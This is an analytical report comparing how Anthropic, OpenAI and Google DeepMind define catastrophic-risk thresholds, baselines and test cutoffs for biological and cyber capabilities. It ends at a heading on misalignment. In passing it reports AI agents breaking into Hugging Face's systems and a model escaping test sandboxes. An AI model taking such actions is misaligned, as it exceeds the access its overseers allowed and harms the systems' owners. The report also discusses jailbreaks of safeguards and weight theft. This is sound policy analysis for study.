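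Anthropic has shown that it can publish a rough estimate on a sensitive subject. In May 2025, it predicted that highly effective jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that worked across its biological safeguards would be publicly known on no more than one day in every five to ten. That estimate could interest an attacker at least as much as a figure for yearly risk, and it gave readers a prediction to check. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such public jailbreak in the previous six months or more, but that fixing the ones it had found privately took longer than it had hoped.

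Anthropic could share the details that really are dangerous with reviewers in confidence. But it doesn't say whether the assessment it shares with its testing partners includes the calculation behind the 2.8 figure, or whether any partner has checked that calculation.

### The thresholds after February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Version 3 gave up this approach because the total risk depends on several developers, which makes reducing it a collective action problem.

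Anthropic now recommends an industry-wide standard for models that might help people with basic training make known weapons. Under it, developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The standard doesn't specify how large an increase is significant, so it isn't a risk tolerance either. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' biological thresholds all use a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that this ambiguity leaves each developer to judge how much uplift is acceptable.

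Anthropic kept the figure of 2.8 in its February 2026 risk report, listing it as the "ASL-3 threshold" for the trial. In 2025, it had been the top of the acceptable range, with a zone of uncertainty between it and 5. Anthropic didn't mention the 5 or the 0.8 in the 2026 entry, or explain the 2.8. For the long virology tasks, it kept the upper cutoff of 80% and left out the lower one of 50%. A reader with only the 2026 table would think that each test had always had a single threshold.

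The 2.8 multiple had also become less important. Since releasing Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 safeguards for every model of similar or greater general ability, as judged by automated tests, so a badly chosen multiple is less dangerous. Anthropic reserves the expensive trials for less capable models that might qualify for ASL-2. It didn't repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and reported Opus 4's result instead. The multiple could still matter for a smaller model. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic keeps under ASL-2, scored 76% on one of the virology tasks, just under the remaining cutoff.

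In the same report, Anthropic acknowledged significant uncertainty about the risk from Opus 4 and later models, and said only that its ASL-3 models "potentially" meet the capability threshold. It gave three reasons: it doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much practical know-how matters, and its tests use safer substitutes for the real tasks. Laboratory evidence hadn't resolved the disagreement about know-how. In a 2024 pilot with eight people, Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped with basic laboratory work, but the participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well. It then co-sponsored a larger laboratory study with novices.

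Anthropic still judged its overall contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible", and thought the same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices. Two people could both agree with "very low" while one has in mind a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a million, though giving a number might suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

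The baseline also seems to have changed. In the risk report, Anthropic describes the danger as uplift well beyond "what's currently available on the public internet", rather than beyond the tools of 2023. If this is now the baseline, it moves over time, which allows risk creep, and an uplift limit calculated against the 2023 baseline wouldn't automatically apply.

### CB-1, CB-2 and the judgement of experts

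Anthropic's current policy has two tiers for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, much like the 2025 threshold without its radiological and nuclear parts. CB-2 covers novel weapons. In a February 2026 report, published before it revised the CB-2 threshold in May, Anthropic described the danger as moderately resourced groups making weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and quoted an estimate that the pandemic caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths. This is the closest the company comes to defining severity. For known weapons, it says only that the damage could be catastrophic.

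The link between tests and the threshold is even weaker for novel weapons than for known ones. Anthropic wrote that it hadn't yet developed detailed threat models showing which kinds of AI help would matter most, and that the threat from novel weapons is inherently difficult to connect to capability tests. It said it was unclear how one test, on creative biology, related to any threshold.

Anthropic used a precise cutoff in one trial, in which experts with doctorates worked with a model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic treated an average of at least 1.8 critical failures per protocol as ruling out the dangerous capability, and protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 5.6. If failures were scattered at random, an average of 1.8 would leave about one protocol in six with none, while 5.6 would leave about one in 270. Opus 4.6 was therefore well clear of the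 cutoff, but experts using a model that barely met it might produce a usable protocol fairly often. Anthropic may have had good reasons to accept this, or the failures may not be random, but it gives no explanation alongside the cutoff.

A separate trial asked experts to produce reports on novel biological work. Anthropic reports that some examples concerned some of the experts, but none concerned all of them. It is unclear whether this is reassuring, because Anthropic doesn't say how many experts would have to be concerned to raise an alarm. Requiring all of them to agree would set a much higher bar than requiring only one.

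Anthropic also expressed later judgements in words. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it called the model's uplift for people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons "limited", and noted some uncertainty. Describing uplift in words avoids the false precision of the 2.8 figure, but outsiders then need to know who made the judgement and how.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, found that the CB-2 assessment depended mostly on the model's failures in sessions with human testers, where it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these evaluations, with only three commenting on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test hadn't brought out the model's full ability, but they needed more information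 to be certain.

They were most concerned that Anthropic hadn't asked third parties to make a preliminary assessment of the model or to verify its claims about CB-2. This omission weakens the argument that vetted outsiders can check what the public can't see. Three well-chosen chemists might still have judged correctly. But when a threshold is defined only in words, expert judgement replaces a test cutoff, so the record would need to include who the experts were, what they saw and where they disagreed.

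### Which of the six steps are public

Anthropic has published some information about most of the steps from an accepted level of harm to a test score, but it hasn't published any probability or frequency of harm that it tolerates.

| Step | What Anthropic has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity definition | "Catastrophic" harm; for novel weapons, damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | A number of deaths or an amount of damage |
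| 2. Tolerated probability or frequency | Phrases such as "acceptable levels" and "significantly more likely" | Any figure or range |
| 3. Threat scenario and baseline | The attackers' background, the need for long-term help, and the tools of 2023 as a baseline | The route to a weapon, the number of attempts and the unaided success rate |
| 4. Effect of the capability on risk | The existence of a probabilistic model | Its structure, inputs and results |
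| 5. Capability level and safety margin | Thresholds in words, and real-world uplift of 2.8 and 5 times | The calculation behind the multiples, and any margin |
| 6. Test score | Cutoffs for several tests, some based on expert performance | Evidence that links the scores to real-world uplift |

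## OpenAI's High and Critical tiers

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has put numbers on the harm it most wants to prevent. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines this severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each domain it tracks. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

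In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI has published its definition of severity and has now applied the Critical tier to a model, so an outsider can try to trace the reasoning from the thousands of deaths in that definition to particular test results.

### The severity figures

OpenAI explains its severity definition in one sentence of a footnote. It says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. This reason supports choosing a large number, but it would support 500 deaths or 100,000 about as well as the "thousands" OpenAI chose.

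OpenAI's first version of the framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* from December 2023, gave the same dollar figure but referred to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". By April 2025, OpenAI had replaced "many" with "thousands", but it did not include this in its list of twelve key changes.

The definition also leaves unclear whether severe harm has to come from a single event. Suppose an ordinary cyberattack costs its victims $2 million. A model that enabled 100,000 extra attacks would cause $200 billion of damage, which is severe only if the attacks are counted together. OpenAI tracks only risks whose harms are immediate or can't be remedied, which suggests that the harm has to come from a single event.

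OpenAI published a second, much lower severity figure in May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Even if "thousands" of deaths means only 2,000, the new figure for deaths is 40 times lower, and the financial figure is at least 200 times lower. Yet the capability thresholds are almost the same. The top tier for cyberattacks repeats the wording of Critical, and the upper two tiers for biology closely match High and Critical.

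If OpenAI had calculated its thresholds from the severity definition, such a large change should have moved them. They could reasonably have stayed the same if the death toll from a pathogen attack depends mostly on how the attack goes, since the first model that can help a novice kill 50 people might then also help one kill 5,000. But OpenAI doesn't make this argument. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that it applied relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, so the company probably carried the thresholds over.

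### A pathway without a probability

OpenAI describes an "associated risk of severe harm" beside each threshold, and these descriptions are the closest thing in the framework to a derivation. In the paraphrases below, a "hardened" system is one its owners have strengthened against attack.

| Tier | What the model can do | Risk that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give people with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Terrorist attacks with known kinds of weapons become significantly more likely and frequent |
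| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | A new agent as severe as the worst known ones could kill millions of people, and society would have few defences |
| Cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Automation increases the volume of existing kinds of attack and may upset the balance between attackers and defenders |
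| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal | A single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure |

Each entry in the last column is a short threat scenario that describes a believable pathway from the capability to a disaster but gives no probability. The entry for High in biology describes likelihood and frequency as rising "significantly", which could mean by 20% or by a factor of 20. The cyber entries don't give a number of deaths or a dollar figure, so a reader can't check whether they meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

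The pathways explain why these abilities are worrying, but not why OpenAI set the thresholds where it did. It could have written the biology threshold for people with no scientific training, or for people with a master's degree, without changing the text in the risk column.

The rules for choosing which dangers to track also don't include probability. A risk counts as "plausible" if someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm, however unlikely that pathway is. The tiers differ in the kind of danger they cover. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the summary that accompanied the 2025 version, High capabilities could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical capabilities could introduce unprecedented ones.

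A higher tier based on novelty doesn't always mean more risk. In an invented example, a High capability adds a 1 in 100 chance per year of an attack that kills 5,000 people, which is 50 expected deaths a year. A Critical capability adds a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 2 million people, which is 2 expected deaths a year. More caution may still be sensible for the new danger because nobody has experience defending against it, but that is a judgement about values and uncertainty that OpenAI doesn't spell out.

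If OpenAI has a risk tolerance, it is in the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the company doesn't say how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, similarly complains that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Its author was also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially those for cyber.

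OpenAI goes slightly further in its document for regulators. It says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. It promises to document why it considers the risks acceptable, but it gives no estimates alongside the tiers and doesn't define "acceptable". If the estimates exist, OpenAI could publish at least a broad range.

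### Fixed and moving baselines

OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological weapons relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It doesn't explain why it chose that year, but the likely purpose is to exclude capable chatbots from the baseline, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI also requires a tracked harm to be "net new", meaning people couldn't cause it in the same way with existing tools, and gives 2021 as an example cutoff for those tools. The cyber thresholds have no baseline year, and those for AI self-improvement use 2024.

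Anthropic's 2025 trial used the tools of 2023 as its baseline. GPT-4 was publicly available that year, so Anthropic's wording may allow a comparison with people who have an early chatbot, while OpenAI's wording doesn't. The same new model could therefore provide more uplift by OpenAI's standard.

The choice between a fixed year and a moving baseline can matter even more. Suppose 1 in 1,000 attempted attacks would succeed with the tools of 2021, a rival's model has raised this to 4 in 1,000, and OpenAI's next model would raise it to 5 in 1,000. The new model multiplies the chance of success by 5 compared with 2021, but only by 1.25 compared with the rival's model. A company that acted whenever a model at least doubled the chance would therefore act only under the fixed baseline. If every developer used the moving baseline, the result would be the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

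A baseline fixed at a past year avoids this problem but becomes harder to test against over time. Anyone who runs a trial today has to keep the control group away from chatbots, search engines with AI summaries, and chatbot-written web pages. A fixed baseline also doesn't measure how much harm a company would prevent by holding its model back, because that depends on what attackers can use instead.

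OpenAI in effect uses both kinds of baseline. Its biology threshold is fixed to 2021, but its internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other developers' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. A separate clause lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

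A reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict filters on OpenAI's model will frustrate legitimate biologists and stop few attackers. But the clause makes the strength of OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on its least careful competitor. And since "meaningfully" has no numerical definition, a series of small adjustments could gradually increase the risk.

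### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, but named no test and gave no score. Without waiting for a firmer conclusion, OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

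On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It published some of the evidence that day in *Path to Astra* (2026) and more two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company planned to release the model soon but restrict its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

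OpenAI first cited Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. This is weak evidence that Astra reached the threshold, which concerns unknown flaws. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, because in one task it failed with the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

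The most relevant evidence came from tests supervised by OpenAI's own experts. They gave Astra source code and standard tools, and asked it to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the public version. It succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours.

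OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so the two models' results give a rough idea of where the line between the tiers might be. The last two tests in the table come from Irregular, an outside security company.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: working out how software operates without its source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking out of restricted software environments and similar defences | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
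| FrontierCyber: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attack tasks solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

OpenAI didn't state what score would count as Critical on any of these tests in its September announcement or in the system card's account of the cyber results. On FrontierCyber, Sol would fall below a cutoff of either 40 or 80 challenges and Astra would exceed it, so a future model that solved 60 could belong in either tier.

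This is surprising because the Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests in advance. The company may have set such thresholds for cyber without publishing them. But it can't have set them long in advance for every test, because the newer version of ExploitBench includes flaws disclosed as late as August 2026. OpenAI had also retired two of the tests it used for High, because models had become too good at them for the scores to be informative.

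### How judgement filled the gap

Because the threshold had no cutoff, OpenAI had to compare the evidence with the threshold's wording. Some of the wording fits well, because the experts gave no guidance, which matches "without human intervention", and the attacks worked against real products.

Other parts of the wording leave more room for judgement. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, while OpenAI's supervised tests covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular tested additional targets, including mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra also solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved too.

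These findings don't necessarily conflict. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened", and they may have given the model different amounts of time or computing power. A model can also meet the threshold under a second criterion, which requires new attack strategies against hardened targets but doesn't specify a number of targets. However, OpenAI's summary of its decision paraphrases the first criterion, and the company doesn't explain how it arrived at "many".

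OpenAI probably made the right decision. A model that can break into a current browser without expert help is dangerous enough to justify stronger safeguards, whether or not two or three products count as "many". The company also chose the more burdensome classification. The framework expressly allows this kind of "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence.

The lack of a cutoff would matter more if OpenAI had reached the opposite conclusion. It could have pointed to the unsolved challenges, said that Astra hadn't defeated "many" fully hardened systems, and kept the model at High. Outsiders would have had no published number to cite in an objection. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it, although the board of directors can reverse those decisions. In the public account of the cyber tests, OpenAI doesn't name its experts or say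 whether any disagreed.

OpenAI could have fixed a cutoff in advance without tying it to a particular benchmark, using a rule such as "working attacks on at least three of ten widely used, fully updated products, within 48 hours each and without expert hints". This would answer the objection that cyber tests become outdated within months. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and reached Critical by September, so a benchmark score chosen in 2025 might have been useless. The number three would still need a justification, but outsiders could check whether a model had reached it.

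### The cutoffs for biology

OpenAI does publish cutoffs for biology in the same system card. Four tests concern the High threshold. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated scores that count refusals as successes.

| Test | Source of the cutoff | Cutoff | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | Roughly the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
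| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in writing | Experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four cutoffs when refusals were counted as successes, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI doesn't say whether exceeding two cutoffs would have been enough for that treatment.

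Readers can see where these numbers come from, but not why an 80th-percentile expert is the right comparison. The choice is arbitrary. For the virology test, Anthropic used results from the same research but set its cutoff at the experts' average of 22.1%, so a model that scored 25% would be above Anthropic's cutoff and below OpenAI's. The last group had only 12 people, so its 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three of them. None of the four cutoffs involves novices with the tools of 2021, even though the capability threshold does. OpenAI also draws on earlier laboratory studies of uplift, but the table's cutoffs are based only on experts' scores.

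For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra didn't reach the cutoff on any of them. OpenAI set three of these cutoffs after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted each time that it was hard to choose a number. It calls the values preliminary and expects to change them.

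A survey like this could be a valid step in deriving the cutoffs if it asked experts how well a model must predict protein behaviour before the risk of a new pathogen rises by a stated amount. Their answers would then connect the score to harm. OpenAI hasn't said what it asked the experts or how much their answers differed. Readers can therefore trace the cutoffs only to 14 unnamed experts, though that is still further than anyone outside Anthropic can trace the figure of 2.8.

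### The promised rewrite

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. It also said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, which it hadn't yet written.

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gave two reasons for a broader approach: Astra's abilities, and a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the plan as a rewrite. OpenAI gave no publication date for the revised framework. Two weeks later, it designated Astra as Critical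 under the existing wording and declared the new safeguards sufficient for release.

Searches up to December 2026 found no rewritten framework, though OpenAI may have published one that they missed. The company has changed its practices in the meantime. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes OpenAI's safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case could include the missing reasoning about acceptable risk, since judging a system "safe enough" requires some standard.

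In August, OpenAI announced goals of unifying its safeguards across training and deployment and reflecting the abilities of future models. The goals didn't include explaining the severity figures, the year 2021 or the meaning of "many". A new version could therefore improve the safeguards considerably without making the thresholds easier to trace.

### How far each tier can be traced

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about the first step, since its severity definition includes numbers. For biology, it also discloses where most of its test cutoffs came from. The second step is missing for both biology and cyber, and OpenAI has not publicly connected its cyber thresholds to a test score.

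| Step | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity definition | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars; no reason for the figures | The same definition, though one of OpenAI's scenarios involves only "multibillion-dollar" consequences |
| 2. Tolerated probability or frequency | None; safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | None; the same phrase |
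| 3. Threat scenario and baseline | Types of attacker and the tools of 2021; OpenAI shares detailed scenarios only with selected outsiders | Three broad scenarios: a self-spreading attack, disruption of critical infrastructure and a major financial intrusion; no baseline year |
| 4. Effect of the capability on risk | "Significantly" more likely and frequent attacks at High; no estimate | A possible shift in favour of attackers at High; no estimate |
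| 5. Capability level and safety margin | Thresholds in words; OpenAI may assume that a model has crossed one if it can't rule this out | The same approach, as with Astra in August 2026 |
| 6. Test score | Published cutoffs from expert scores, expert advice and surveys; no link to a level of risk | No published cutoff for Critical; a judgement based on several tests |

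## Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels. If a model crosses the threshold, the company investigates while there should still be time to prepare safeguards. The gap between the two ought to be easier to justify than most thresholds, because it depends mainly on how fast models improve and how often they are tested.

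Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, contains the current rules. It defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the ability level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. An alert threshold is the level that triggers a warning.

Google DeepMind introduced Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in May 2024 for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. In February 2025, it added recommendations for how well to protect a model at each level from theft. That September, it said it had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest treatment. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework added Tracked Capability Levels for dangers that are significant but less than severe.

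### From a path to harm to a critical level

Google DeepMind describes how it chooses CCLs in one sentence. It analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the CCLs as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. In terms of the six steps, the company moves directly from threat scenarios to capability levels.

The results for the two domains are:

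- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the CCL if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help, in the company's "reference scenarios", to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".
- For cyberattacks, a model reaches the CCL if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at the same scale.

Both levels describe the harm that results from a model's capabilities, rather than the capabilities themselves, such as correcting a virologist's protocol or breaking into an up-to-date browser. To decide whether a model has reached either level, someone has to estimate how much harm the model would add. Koessler and colleagues recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds because such estimates are so unreliable, but a capability threshold worded in terms of harm still depends on them.

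"Additional expected harm at severe scale" could also mean either that the added expected harm must itself be severe, or that any added expected harm from a severe event counts. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. Suppose a model raises the chance that a group kills 100,000 people from 1 in 10 million to 2 in 10 million. The model adds 0.01 expected deaths, which is far below the CCL under the first meaning but enough to reach it under the second. Google DeepMind presumably doesn't intend the second meaning, since almost any useful model would qualify, but the first requires a numerical threshold. The company refers readers to a glossary for its terms, but even an exact definition of "severe" wouldn't establish how likely a severe event may become.

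The baseline is clearer. Google DeepMind measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. But like OpenAI, it also considers rival models and their safeguards when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

It makes sense to keep a cybersecurity CCL general and put the details in the alert threshold, where the company can revise them. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes clear cyber thresholds as inherently difficult to set, because people keep finding new flaws and patching old ones. A CCL that named particular skills might be out of date within a year.

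### How an alert gives warning

Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" that test for the specific threats in its scenarios. For these tests, it tries to give the model the tools and computing power that a real user might add. An alert threshold may combine test scores with expert assessments and other information, so it isn't necessarily a cutoff score on a test.

If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the CCL and prepares a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. A model that has reached the CCL also needs a safety case, a type of structured argument that OpenAI now uses too, and an internal body must approve the remaining risk before external release.

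The gap between the two lines has a stated purpose. It should be wide enough that the company notices a model approaching the CCL before it next carries out a full assessment. If the alert threshold were a single score, this would give

alert score = score at the CCL − (expected gain per month × months until the next assessment).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 80 corresponds to the CCL, models gain 4 points a month, and the next full assessment is five months away. The alert score should then be 60. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, the alert score should drop to 40, or the company should test twice as often. Google DeepMind applies the same logic when it says it may test more frequently or adjust its alert thresholds if rapid progress makes the "safety buffer" inadequate. But its framework doesn't include the size of the buffer or the assumed rate of progress.

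The calculation also depends on knowing which score corresponds to the CCL, and an error in that score shifts the alert threshold too. If the CCL is really reached at 65 rather than 80, an alert at 60 leaves just over one month of warning instead of five.

Google DeepMind may also change an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This is sensible if the original threshold was too low, since people would learn to ignore warnings that were constantly false. But a company under commercial pressure could also use such a change to dismiss a genuine warning. Outsiders could more easily tell whether a change was justified if the company published the old and new thresholds and the reason for each change.

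### What the Gemini models have reached

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that monitors companies' documents. Once a model has reached the threshold, the alert can't show whether later models are just above it or almost at the CCL. Google DeepMind then needs further tests, or a new threshold, to measure the remaining distance.

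In October 2026, Google DeepMind released the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* for a more capable model. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed the 217-page report in *Gemini 4 Argon* and quoted its main conclusion. Google DeepMind couldn't rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" the CCLs for cyberattacks and weapons, the latter because of biological information. The company said it had introduced safeguards in response.

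"Approaching" is a weaker claim than "reaching", which is the word that matters for a safety case. It is also weaker than OpenAI's August statement about Astra. But Mowshowitz described Argon's capabilities in his summary as "potentially crossing key thresholds". The two descriptions could lead to different obligations under the framework, and a published distance from the CCL would have made it clearer which was right.

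Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but was frustrated that he often couldn't tell what the scores meant, and he found the table of thresholds confusing. This matters for tracing because a score helps outsiders only if they know which result would have changed the decision. He observed that developers increasingly run many tests and then judge the overall picture, which works only if they respect the spirit of their rules. He considers the practical decisions of the three leading laboratories reasonable so far.

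Google has since released a newer model, announced on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). News searches found no safety report for it, although one may exist.

### The argument from theft

Google DeepMind gives its most detailed reasons when it recommends how strongly to protect a model from theft. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can remove its safeguards and use all of its abilities. For each CCL, the company therefore considers what a stolen model would make possible and who might try to steal it.

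It uses security levels from the research organisation RAND, where a higher number means protection against more capable attackers. For both weapons and cyberattacks, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The extra measures may include background checks and a team that looks for intruders around the clock.

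| Critical level | Reason for strong security | Reason not to go higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a theft or leak could be highly damaging | The attackers who would gain most have low to medium resources and probably couldn't carry out a sophisticated theft |
| Cyberattacks | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage, so the costs to innovation probably aren't justified |

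This is closer to a derivation than anything in the wording of the CCLs. Each recommendation follows from claims about attackers, defences and costs, and a critic can dispute any of them. On weapons, for example, a critic could point out that the people who steal a model may not be the ones who use it. A state's hackers could take the weights, and a careless or hostile insider could then leak them to groups that couldn't have stolen them. Google DeepMind might reply that states have little reason to let such a model spread, but the argument as written doesn't cover this route.

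In its cyber argument, Google DeepMind states a trade-off that companies rarely write down. It acknowledges that states might want the model, but recommends protection aimed mainly at weaker attackers, partly because stronger protection would cost too much. This amounts to accepting some risk of theft by a state, although the company doesn't say how much.

However, these arguments are about how to protect a model that has already reached a CCL, and they give no reason for setting the CCL where it is. If the weapons level applied to attackers with only low resources, or to harm ten times smaller, defences would still be hard to build and the attackers would still be bad at stealing the model. The same argument would then support the same security level, so it can't be the reason for choosing one of these thresholds over another.

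With a risk tolerance, the same reasoning could locate the threshold. For theft alone,

yearly risk = chance of theft × chance that the stolen model leads to a catastrophe.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 per year and that Security Level 2+ leaves a 1 in 50 chance of theft. A stolen model could then have at most a 1 in 200 chance of leading to a catastrophe that year, and the CCL should be the ability at which a stolen model reaches that chance. If better security cut the chance of theft to 1 in 500, the limit would rise to 1 in 20, and the company could set the CCL higher without exceeding its tolerance.

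An outsider can't work out Google DeepMind's risk tolerance from its published capability threshold and security level. Campos and colleagues' reasoning would allow working backwards from the two, but Google DeepMind states the threshold in words, and nobody has published the chance of theft at Level 2+.

The recommendations are also not firm commitments. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security if it matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. It argues that strong security has limited value to society unless the whole industry adopts it. This is plausible for abilities that several companies' models have, but less so for an ability that only Google's models have.

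### Counting an attacker's costs

In cyberattack research for Google DeepMind, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) examined where AI lowers an attacker's costs. This approach could supply part of what the cyber CCL lacks, because a model's help matters more in the more expensive stages of an attack.

A hypothetical attack costs $100,000: $60,000 to find and exploit a flaw, $30,000 to move through the victim's network, and $10,000 to write deceptive emails. A model that halves the cost of the emails reduces the total by 5%, while one that halves the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw reduces it by 30%. If criminals expect to earn $80,000 from the attack, only the second model makes it profitable, because the total must fall by more than 20%.

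A developer could turn that 20% into a capability threshold, but only after deciding that the extra attacks would do unacceptable damage. Many profitable thefts of $80,000 might never add up to severe harm. The calculation also works poorly for a state that wants to disable a power grid, which doesn't need to make money from the attack. Testers can use cost analysis to choose which skills to measure, and it could help them estimate how a capability changes the number of attacks. But it doesn't determine what size of saving would be unacceptable, and the cyber CCL includes no cost or percentage.

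### Misalignment is no longer only exploratory

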